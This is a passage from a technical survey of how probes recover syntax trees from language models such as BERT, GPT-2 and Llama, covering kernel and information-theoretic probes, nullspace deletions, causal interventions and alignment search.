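Researchers have had the same difficulty attributing results to curvature in other hyperbolic models. Alvarado describes a comparison of four models trained on images and captions, in which removing the final exponential map after training hardly changed the scores. Flat models trained with the same losses for hierarchy did about as well as the hyperbolic ones.

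Evidence from decoder-only models is thin. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how tree-like the distances between raw token vectors are in ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Its measure is 0 for a perfect tree and, by the triangle inequality, can't exceed 0.5. Yet the paper reports medians of about 0.995 in the middle layers of one model, so either the calculation or the stated formula must be wrong. This makes its conclusion that middle layers are the least tree-like unreliable. Even if the values were correct, a subspace could contain a tree that the raw distances don't show.

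Flat distances can represent at least one hierarchy in large language models. Nava and Wyart cite earlier work that used linear maps of the models' activations to recover distances in the WordNet hierarchy.

### The kernel probe

White and colleagues changed the distance in another way. The structural probe's squared distance can be written with three dot products:

‖*Bh*<sub>*i*</sub> − *Bh*<sub>*j*</sub>‖² = κ(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*i*</sub>) − 2κ(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*j*</sub>) + κ(*h*<sub>*j*</sub>, *h*<sub>*j*</sub>), where κ(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*j*</sub>) = (*Bh*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>T</sup>(*Bh*<sub>*j*</sub>).

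They replaced κ with a non-linear function called a kernel. A suitable kernel computes the dot product that two vectors would have after some non-linear transformation, possibly into infinitely many dimensions, without carrying out the transformation. The probe still learns only the matrix *B*, so it has the same number of parameters as before.

The most successful choice was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

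κ(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*j*</sub>) = exp(−‖*Bh*<sub>*i*</sub> − *Bh*<sub>*j*</sub>‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. White and colleagues tested it on the final layer of multilingual BERT.

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Gain | Distance correlation, linear | Distance correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 2.6 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
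| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 4.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 3.2 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 8.4 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 2.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF kernel had the highest UUAS in all six languages. A polynomial kernel beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in every language. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

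That conclusion does not follow from the RBF scores. With this kernel, the squared distance between two words is

2 − 2 exp(−*D*²/2σ²),

where *D* is the structural probe's unsquared distance for the same matrix *B*. The expression grows whenever *D* grows. For any given *B*, both probes therefore rank all pairs of words in the same order and draw the same minimum spanning tree. A linear probe with the RBF probe's matrix would have exactly the same UUAS, so the gain can only come from training, which arrived at a better matrix.

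This may be because the formula caps the squared distance at 2, so the probe can't match a tree distance of 3 or 10 and gains almost nothing by moving distant words still farther apart. Training therefore concentrates on separating linked words from unlinked ones, which is what UUAS rewards. White and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the distance correlation did not improve consistently. They also write their linear baseline with ordinary instead of squared distances, which would put the baseline at a disadvantage if they trained it that way.

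They explain the kernel's success by its resemblance to attention. BERT computes an attention weight proportional to

exp((*Kh*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>T</sup>(*Qh*<sub>*j*</sub>)/√*d*),

where *K* and *Q* are learned matrices (this *Q* has nothing to do with the one in the Poincaré probe) and *d* is the number of dimensions they map to. If all transformed vectors have length 1 and σ² = √*d*, the RBF kernel has the same form up to a constant factor, with *B* in place of both matrices. But *K* and *Q* generally differ, so a word can attend strongly to another without the reverse being true, whereas a distance is symmetric. No attention layer reads the final-layer vectors either. White and colleagues reply that each layer makes only small changes to the vectors it receives, so the final ones should resemble those that attention does read.

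Attention also gives a reason to take linear probes seriously, because it first multiplies the vectors by matrices and applies the exponential only to the resulting scores.

### The argument from mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the usual preference for simple probes. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Asking how much a vector *R* reveals about a linguistic property *T*, such as part of speech, means asking for their mutual information, *I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*). *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the vector.
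2. No probe can do better than the ideal reader. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate of the mutual information, however complex it is.
3. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone. By the data-processing inequality, processing a message can't add information about anything, so the vectors contain no more information about syntax than the sentence does.
4. Two different sentences practically never get identical vectors, because the possible sentences can be numbered one by one, while the space of vectors is continuous. In principle, one could recover the sentence from its vectors, so they also contain no less information about syntax.

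The sentence and its vectors therefore contain the same amount of information about syntax. A perfect probe would measure how far the words of a language determine its syntax, not any property of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that extracts syntax from the vectors and one that learns the syntax itself.

This argument does not depend on training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights also almost surely give every input its own vectors. By this measure, an untrained network therefore contains as much syntax as BERT.

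Pimentel and colleagues also used large probes to estimate the information in eleven languages, comparing multilingual BERT with fastText's static word vectors. For the type of relation between two linked English words, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits. FastText reduced this to 1.00 bit and BERT to 0.45. The difference is 12% of the initial uncertainty, the largest in any of the languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

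The Turkish result would be impossible with perfect probes, because a contextual embedding identifies its word and so contains all the information in that word's static vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data. Their estimates therefore partly measure how easily a probe can learn to extract the information. They accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

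### Counting the bits a probe needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Voita and Titov, gives one such definition. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of word vectors, but only Alice knows the labels. The description length is the number of bits she must send to tell Bob all the labels. If a probe assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits.

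Bob also needs the probe, but in the online version of the method, Alice never sends it. She sends the first few labels without using a probe, both of them train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next batch. They then retrain it on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process.

An invented example with eight words and two possible labels compares a regular property with an arbitrary one:

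| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Regular: probability of correct label | Regular: bits | Arbitrary: probability of correct label | Arbitrary: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 | Nothing | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Next 2 | 2 labels | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| Last 4 | 4 labels | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| Total | | | 2.60 | | 5.53 |

With enough further training, both probes might end up equally accurate, but the arbitrary labels would still have taken twice as many bits to send. Sending the labels without a probe would take 8 bits.

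Voita and Titov found that a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on ELMo's input layer, was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags than on real parts of speech, 96.3% against 93.7%. But the description length, the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe sizes on this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the description length was always shorter for the real ones.

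A second version of the method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones, which mutual information can't do. Voita and Titov needed 175 kilobits to encode grammatical relation labels with ELMo's input layer, 106 with random layers on top of it and 74 with the trained first layer. Random mixing of context thus accounts for about two thirds of the reduction and training for the rest.

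The method still requires choosing a type of probe. Its results changed little with the size of the hidden layers, but a code based on linear probes and one based on deep networks could rank two representations differently.

### Information for a limited reader

Another reply to Pimentel and colleagues makes the choice of reader part of the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set *V* of permitted prediction methods, for instance all linear classifiers. They define *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *X*) as the lowest average cost, −log *p*, that any method in *V* can achieve when predicting *Y* from *X*. The usable information is the reduction in cost compared with predicting without *X*:

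*I*<sub>*V*</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *X*).

If *V* contains every possible method, this is mutual information. With a restricted *V*, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about the topic until someone decrypts the message.

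A small example shows how a network could do the same for a linear classifier. Suppose four vectors are equally common, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and each is labeled by whether its two coordinates agree. The vector determines the label, so their mutual information is one bit. But no line separates the two classes, and the best linear classifier gives each label a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0. If a layer appends the product of the coordinates, the vectors become (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). A linear classifier can now read the label from the last coordinate, so the usable information rises to one bit, although the mutual information has not changed.

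Step 3 of Pimentel and colleagues' argument therefore fails for limited readers. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics but reject step 1, because they do not think probing should estimate mutual information. They point out that assigning each sentence a unique number would preserve all its information, yet BERT's vectors are clearly more useful. They treat the form of a probe as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and cite the Poincaré and kernel probes as refinements of Hewitt and Manning's original hypothesis.

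They also extended the measure to estimate how much a layer adds to a baseline. They compared a linear probe that receives both the input-layer vector and the layer's own vector with one that receives only the input-layer vector. For parts of speech in ELMo, subtracting the input layer's score had given 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent loss therefore concerned information already available in the input layer, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that fading word identity distorts comparisons between layers.

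### What "linear" means

In probing, "linear" describes how easily a probe can extract a property. One reason to use a linear probe is that attention also begins with linear maps, so the next layer can extract linearly readable information in one step. The linear representation hypothesis makes a stronger claim, about how a network stores features.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear map can isolate the plane of the circle, and a linear classifier can identify each day, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the others. But a single direction can't represent the cyclic order of the week, in which Sunday is next to Monday.

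A non-linear probe's higher score is just as ambiguous. The RBF kernel raised UUAS, but a linear map could produce every tree that the kernel probe produced. The non-linear flat probes and the Poincaré probe are better evidence of non-linear structure, but they score about four points above the linear probe's UUAS of about 80. A linear probe can therefore recover most of the syntax that these probes find in BERT, though Chen and colleagues' results do not settle how BERT stores the rest.

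If any non-linear map were allowed, even experiments that change a model's vectors would not settle how it stores information. Sutter and colleagues studied Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Ann and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ann". They hypothesised that a model represents whether the two names appear in the same order both times. To test this, they transformed the middle-layer vectors with an invertible map, replaced some coordinates with those from another sentence, reversed the map and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

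With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, the output almost always changed as predicted, even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The test therefore could not distinguish these networks from ones that had learned the task. With a map limited to rotations and reflections, the output matched the predictions almost perfectly only in the fully trained network.

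## Whether models use the subspaces that probes find

A probe can detect a property that the network does not use. Later layers multiply each vector by fixed matrices, and if these matrices send a direction to zero, nothing stored along it can affect the output. The property may be detectable only because it correlates with something the network does use, or it may be left over from earlier layers.

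Testing whether a network uses a property therefore requires an intervention. Researchers have deleted or reversed properties in BERT's vectors, and have changed the vectors so that a probe decodes a different syntax tree from them.

### Deleting a property one direction at a time

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted linguistic properties from BERT-base and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. Their tool was iterative nullspace projection:

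1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the component of every vector along the classifier's weights. If *w* is a weight vector of length 1, *h* becomes *h* − (*w*<sup>T</sup>*h*)*w*, and the classifier now gives every word the same score. A classifier for many labels has one weight vector per label, so each round can remove that many directions.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, because the property may still be readable along other directions.
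4. Repeat until a new classifier does practically no better than always choosing the most common label.

The four toy verbs from the first section show why one round may not be enough. "Walk", "walked", "sing" and "sang" had the vectors (1, 2, 0), (3, 2, 1), (0, 4, 1) and (2, 4, 2). A classifier with weights (1, 0, 0) separates the tenses, and removing its direction sets the first coordinate to zero. But a classifier with weights (0, −1, 2) can still separate them, because it gives both present forms a score of −2 and both past forms 0. After a second round, only one dimension is left. The verbs lie along it in the order "walk", "walked", "sing", "sang", so no threshold separates the tenses.

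Two of the three dimensions are now gone. If the first classifier had used the weights (2, 0, 1), which match the step from present to past, one round would have been enough. Iterative projection can therefore delete much more than the property itself.

### What BERT's word predictions depend on

Elazar and colleagues deleted six properties from BERT's last layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for inputs in which the word to predict was visible. BERT normally gets 94% of these words right.

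| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted (of 768) | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
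| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part-of-speech information matters to the model's predictions. When the word was masked, deleting the directions that encode the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

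Phrase boundaries are easy to read from BERT's last layer, but the model's predictions hardly depend on them there. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers, and deleting them from the middle layers somewhat lowered its accuracy at predicting masked words.

The test is nearly useless for dependency relations, the property closest to the structural probe's trees, because deleting 738 of 768 directions ruins the predictions whichever ones are chosen. For masked words, the method counted 820 deleted directions, more than the vectors' 768 dimensions, and both kinds of deletion left an accuracy of 4.67%. Elazar and colleagues still conclude that BERT needs dependency information. But when they restored the correct relation labels and retrained the network's output step, accuracy on visible words recovered only to 74%, so the deletion had also removed other information.

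They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction (a rank correlation of 0.085). This is weak evidence, because it rests on six properties, and a probe for named entities can score 86% by always giving the same answer. After subtracting the share of the most common label from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy is 0.77. That figure is also unreliable, because the loss depends partly on how many directions the method deleted. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can find information the network doesn't use.

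### Changing agreement

Hernandez and Andreas deleted far fewer dimensions. In BERT's last layer, they found a three-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of verbs, such as singular and plural forms, and a four-dimensional one that does the same for nouns. They tested BERT on sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay", masking either the subject or the main verb.

Without the verb subspace, BERT favored the correct verb form less strongly but chose subjects as well as before. Without the noun subspace, it chose subjects less well but favored the correct verb form as strongly as before. Hernandez and Andreas show these changes only in scatter plots and give no average. BERT still predicted the right kind of word for each gap, since the total probability of verbs in the verb's position fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. Iterative nullspace projection had larger but less selective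 effects.

These few dimensions thus help BERT choose between singular and plural. But only the output step follows the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show how BERT works out which noun the verb should agree with.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) addressed that question more directly. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" stands outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, it should choose "are", to agree with "officers".

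They used nullspace projection to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. They then changed the masked verb's vector only along these directions, setting the signs of its components to place the word either inside or outside the clause and multiplying the components by 4. A component of 1.5, for example, became 6 or −6. All training sentences were in the past tense, in which most English verbs don't show number, so the directions were unlikely to encode singular and plural directly.

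Placing the verb inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong form by up to 14 percentage points. Placing it outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, from a starting value of only 8%. The reduction reached 16 points in cases where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form. The probability hardly changed in sentences where both nouns had the same number. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less well.

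Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers (roughly 5 to 8 of 12) had the predicted effect. Ravfogel and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT ignores the boundary in the other layers, because later layers are non-linear and might transform an edited vector in unexpected ways.

### Rewriting the tree through a probe

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) tested tree distance, which none of these edits involved. It used ambiguous sentences whose readings have different syntax trees. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank could be "were" if the woman saw both falling, or "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause.

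They trained probes on BERT-large, froze them, and then adjusted the word vectors in small steps. Each step moved the vectors in the direction that most reduced the difference between the probe's output and the tree for one of the readings. BERT then filled the blank using the edited vectors.

Edits through distance probes moved BERT's predictions towards the verb form that fitted the chosen tree. With a three-layer non-linear probe, edits towards the two trees had significantly different effects in layers 4 to 21 of 24. The linear probe also worked, but less well, and edits through the probe for depth in the tree had no consistent effect. Edits to a version of BERT trained to answer questions also failed, even though the probes recovered its syntax accurately. Tucker and colleagues report the effect sizes only in charts.

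Such failures are ambiguous, because if a vector contains the same information twice, a probe may read one copy while the network uses the other, and editing the first copy then has no effect. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for such duplication in BERT-base. They estimated that the first half of a word's vector contains 2.2 nats of information about its depth in the tree, the second half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7, so the information in the two halves must overlap. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The overlap alone is not surprising, because even half a vector practically identifies the sentence, as in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about mutual information.

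Changing how the probes were trained gave stronger evidence. The researchers hid a random part of each vector from the probe during training, so that it learned to use every copy of the syntactic information. These probes were worse at parsing, but edits made through them had larger effects. Edits through depth probes now changed BERT's predictions, and edits to the question-answering model changed its predictions too. In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, edits never changed the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. Both models answered "follows" for every test sentence, with or without edits.

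*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) ran a similar experiment on GPT-2, a decoder-only model. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" could be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". The paper's probes predicted the next step of a parser that builds the tree word by word. One probe used the structural probe's distances and depths, and another was a small non-linear network.

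Edits through the non-linear network changed GPT-2's predictions of how the sentence would continue. In the second layer of the small model, the continuation with a new clause became about eight times as likely on average. The paper equates this with 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of 20. Eisape and colleagues call the effects "small in absolute terms". Edits through the geometric probe did not have the expected effect. The evidence that a model uses tree distance is therefore stronger for BERT than for GPT-2. In both models, non-linear probes produced the best edits.

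*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for arithmetic. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered questions such as which month comes four months after June. Probes had found planes in which the model arranges numbers in circles. Further training made the circles sharper and raised accuracy from 36.3% to over 70%. But copying the sharper circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%, while copying the 16 directions along which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. The model may still use the circles, but the directions that probes found were evidently not the most important ones for correcting its errors.

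### Searching by effect

Distributed alignment search chooses a subspace by what happens when one edits it, instead of by how well it predicts labels. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from a hypothesis about a variable that the network computes, for instance whether the subject is singular. The search then goes as follows:

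1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the vectors *b* and *s* at some layer.
2. Rotate both vectors, replace a few coordinates of the rotated base with those of the source, and rotate back. For a single direction *a* of length 1, the result is *b* + (*a*<sup>T</sup>(*s* − *b*))*a*.
3. Let the network continue, and compare its output with what the hypothesis predicts if only that variable changes.
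4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer together.

The score is the share of new pairs for which the swap has the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It rotates the inputs, coded as 0 or 1, by 20° to get two hidden numbers, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Here the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), so changing only the first input should change the output to "true".

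| Hidden vector | Values | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| Source | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |
| Base with first neuron swapped | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 | false |
| Base with first rotated coordinate swapped | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the neuron fails because both neurons contain part of each input. Turning the vector back by 20° separates the inputs, so the swap works.

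Even a perfect score does not establish what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues studied a language model trained to judge whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for this relation, but further analysis showed that it contained the identities of the two words rather than the relation itself.

### Questions, gaps and islands

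*CausalGym* (2024) tests interpretability methods by measuring their effect on a model's grammatical behaviour in English, including subject-verb agreement. Distributed alignment search did very well, but a search that flexible might be able to force almost any output, so the benchmark adds control tasks, as Hewitt and Liang had done for probes.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, used such controls to study a grammatical rule that holds only by degrees. In "I know what she saw", "what" is the object of "saw", and linguists call the empty place after "saw" a gap. English usually forbids a gap in just one of two verb phrases joined by "and", so "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, although "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine. Linguists call a phrase that can't contain such a gap an island.

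In 25 models, how strongly "what" led the model to predict a gap correlated with human ratings of such sentences at 0.54 to 0.80. In three of these models, each with at most about half a billion parameters, Boguraev and Mahowald searched for single directions that switch the model's prediction between a gap and an object in ordinary questions. For each direction, they trained a control on the same sentences with the answers reversed and subtracted the control's effect from the direction's.

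The directions from ordinary questions also worked in the joined phrases, and they worked better the more strongly the model predicted a gap there. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models use the same mechanism in both cases and partly block it in islands.

They then searched for directions that turn clearly unacceptable phrases into acceptable ones. The positions of unedited phrases along these directions correlated with how strongly the model expected a gap. This also held for phrases of intermediate acceptability that were not in the training data. The clusters of word senses in BERT were not evidence of a quantity that varies along a line.

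A search can also fit its training sentences too closely. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found that the search's results fluctuated considerably when the test sentences used new vocabulary. They relied mainly on a method that needs no training and swaps the entire output of an attention head or layer between two sentences. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same few attention heads mattered in seven constructions with gaps. Strengthening the components they identified made models better at judging which sentences are acceptable. They found no such common mechanism for words like "any", which need a context such as a negation or a question.

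### Edits that take an unused path

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised the more basic objection that a swap can have exactly the predicted effect through a pathway the network does not normally use.

For example, suppose a network turns an input *x* into the vector (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is always *x*, and it comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate also contains *x*, but the network doesn't use it to compute the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

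If the base is 1 and the source is 3, their vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the base vector to (2, 1, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as predicted. But the third coordinate has not changed. The edit used the difference in the first coordinate, which the output ignores, to activate the second, which is normally zero. A search that judges directions only by their output cannot distinguish this direction from the correct one, (0, 0, 1), because both give the predicted result.

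Makelov and colleagues reported cases of this kind in GPT-2 models. One can check for them by removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore and repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves (0, 1, 0). The base and source do not differ along that direction, so the effect disappears, whereas it remains with the correct direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

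Even if the reply is right about those cases, the example shows that a successful swap is not enough to establish that a model uses a direction. Meaningful positions of unedited sentences along the direction, as in Boguraev and Mahowald's study of islands, are not enough either, because positions along (1, 1, 0) also increase with *x*. The objection applies less to Kumon and Yanaka's swaps because they exchange whole outputs that the model produced, so no search could combine an ignored direction with a silent one. The evidence for a shared mechanism behind gaps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular direction.

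## Structural probes on large decoder-only models

Most large language models today are decoder-only and far larger than BERT. Researchers have repeated the structural-probe experiment on decoder-only models with up to 27 billion parameters. There is good evidence that a linear map can recover a sentence's syntax tree from these models, mixed evidence that the tree does not depend on particular words or the distance between them, and weak evidence that the models' grammatical choices depend on the tree.

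### A tree without later words

In a decoder-only model, a word's vector stays the same however the sentence continues. A probe therefore predicts the same distance between two words for every continuation, even if the continuations put the words in different places in the parse tree.

In "Even though the band left the party early, we stayed", "party" is the object of "left", so their tree distance is 1. In "Even though the band left the party went on", both words attach to "went", so their distance is 2. BERT can compute different vectors for "left" and "party" in the two sentences because it uses the words that come after them. A decoder-only model uses only the words up to and including each one, which are the same in both sentences, so it computes the same vectors and the probe must get at least one of the distances wrong.

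The reconstructed tree can still be right in both cases. Suppose the probe predicts a distance of 1.5 between "left" and "party", and 1 from "went" to each of them. The minimum spanning tree leaves out the longest side of this triangle, so it links both words to "went". Without "went", it links them to each other. Eisape and colleagues observed this in GPT-2. Before the model had read "went", the probe's tree attached "party" to "left". The vector for "went" was then placed between the vectors for those two words, which changed the tree without changing either vector.

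The handicap may therefore not show up in UUAS, but it is more likely to show up in the distance correlation. Yet GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, had a distance correlation of 0.85, the same as BERT-base. This is less surprising given that few sentences are as ambiguous as this one and that GPT-2 XL has more than ten times as many parameters as BERT-base.

A spanning tree also has to connect all the words read so far, even though the heads of some may not have appeared yet. The parser-like probes of Eisape and colleagues avoid this by keeping unfinished pieces of the tree on a stack, and the non-linear version parsed better than the geometric one. They conclude that GPT-2 may keep something like a stack, though not necessarily in a geometric form. But the non-linear probe may have parsed better only because it learned more from the treebank.

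### Scores from BERT to Gemma 3

Vigneaux and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, training the same 64-row probe on the same trees for five models, including GPT-J, a decoder-only model with 6 billion parameters. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) covered 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, 21 of them decoder-only. Chen and Chin probed the largest models, up to Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Dashes in the table mark figures that the sources show only in charts or do not report.

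| Source | Model | Treebank | Best layer | UUAS | Distance correlation | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | BERT-base | Penn | 7 of 12 | 79.8 | 0.85 | GPT-2 XL |
| Eisape and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Penn | – | – | 0.85 | BERT-base, row above |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | BERT-base | Penn | 8 of 12 | 81.5 | – | Next four rows |
| Same | DeBERTa-v3-base | Penn | 9 of 12 | 78.8 | – | Same group |
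| Same | ModernBERT-base | Penn | 15 of 22 | 76.2 | – | Same group |
| Same | GPT-2 | Penn | 8 of 12 | 77.6 | – | Same group |
| Same | GPT-J | Penn | 8 of 28 | 78.3 | – | Same group |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 32 models | Penn, parsed automatically | Mostly first half | – | – | Each other only |
| Polar probe, 2024 | Llama 2 7B; Mistral 7B | English Web | 16 of 32 | 62.9; 60.6 (head and relation must also be right) | – | BERT-large, 70.2 |
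| Chen and Chin | 13 models, 1 to 27 billion parameters | English Web | Around the middle | 56 to 67 | 0.65 to 0.76 | Each other only |

GPT-2 has as many layers as BERT-base and vectors of the same length, but its UUAS is 3.9 points lower. GPT-J has about 50 times as many parameters as BERT-base, but its UUAS is 3.2 points lower. ModernBERT is an encoder but has the lowest score of the five models, so access to later words does not guarantee a higher score. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe per layer, so small differences are unreliable.

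Chen and Chin's lower scores do not show that larger models represent syntax trees less accurately, because Chen and Chin did not test BERT and used a different treebank from the Penn Treebank. Their treebank contains informal web text, has about 12,000 training sentences instead of 40,000, and follows Universal Dependencies, which attaches function words such as prepositions to content words.

Agarwal and colleagues also used Universal Dependencies, but on the Penn Treebank's sentences. They used a structural probe with 256 rows and subtracted each word's input vector from its later vectors to reduce the influence of word meaning. Their curves for GPT-2 nevertheless closely match those of Eisape and colleagues.

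A wider survey also finds no general disadvantage for decoder-only models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 147 studies that used probes for many kinds of syntactic information. In a regression on 1,577 results, decoder-only models scored 1.8 points higher than other models, with a standard error of 3 points.

Syntax trees can thus be decoded from models other than BERT. However, Chen and Chin tested only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word.

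### Distance, depth and nearby nouns

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested whether a probe finds the link between a subject and its verb equally well however many words separate them, as it should if a model's syntax were fully abstract. They probed layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT-large. In ordinary web text, accuracy fell with the linear distance between the two words and with the depth of the head in the tree. The probes did far better overall than spanning trees built from the raw vectors, but this advantage disappeared for heads ten levels below the root.

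Long edges and deep edges often occur in the same complicated sentences, so the researchers constructed sentences to separate length from depth. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs lengthen the link between subject and verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered the probes' accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost pair, "fox" and "protects", is the most deeply nested, but its words are also the closest together. The polar probe found such inner pairs more often than outer ones, so distance mattered more than depth. The raw vectors did as well as the probes on the innermost pair, presumably because its words are adjacent.

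The depth of a clause affects accuracy when the distance between subject and verb is constant, as in "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", where each subject is next to its verb. Accuracy fell with depth at first but was higher for the first and last clauses than for those in between.

The polar probe's confusion of "keys" and "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are big" was a common error. When a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, the probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. An ungrammatical verb form, as in "The keys to the cabinet is big", made errors more frequent.

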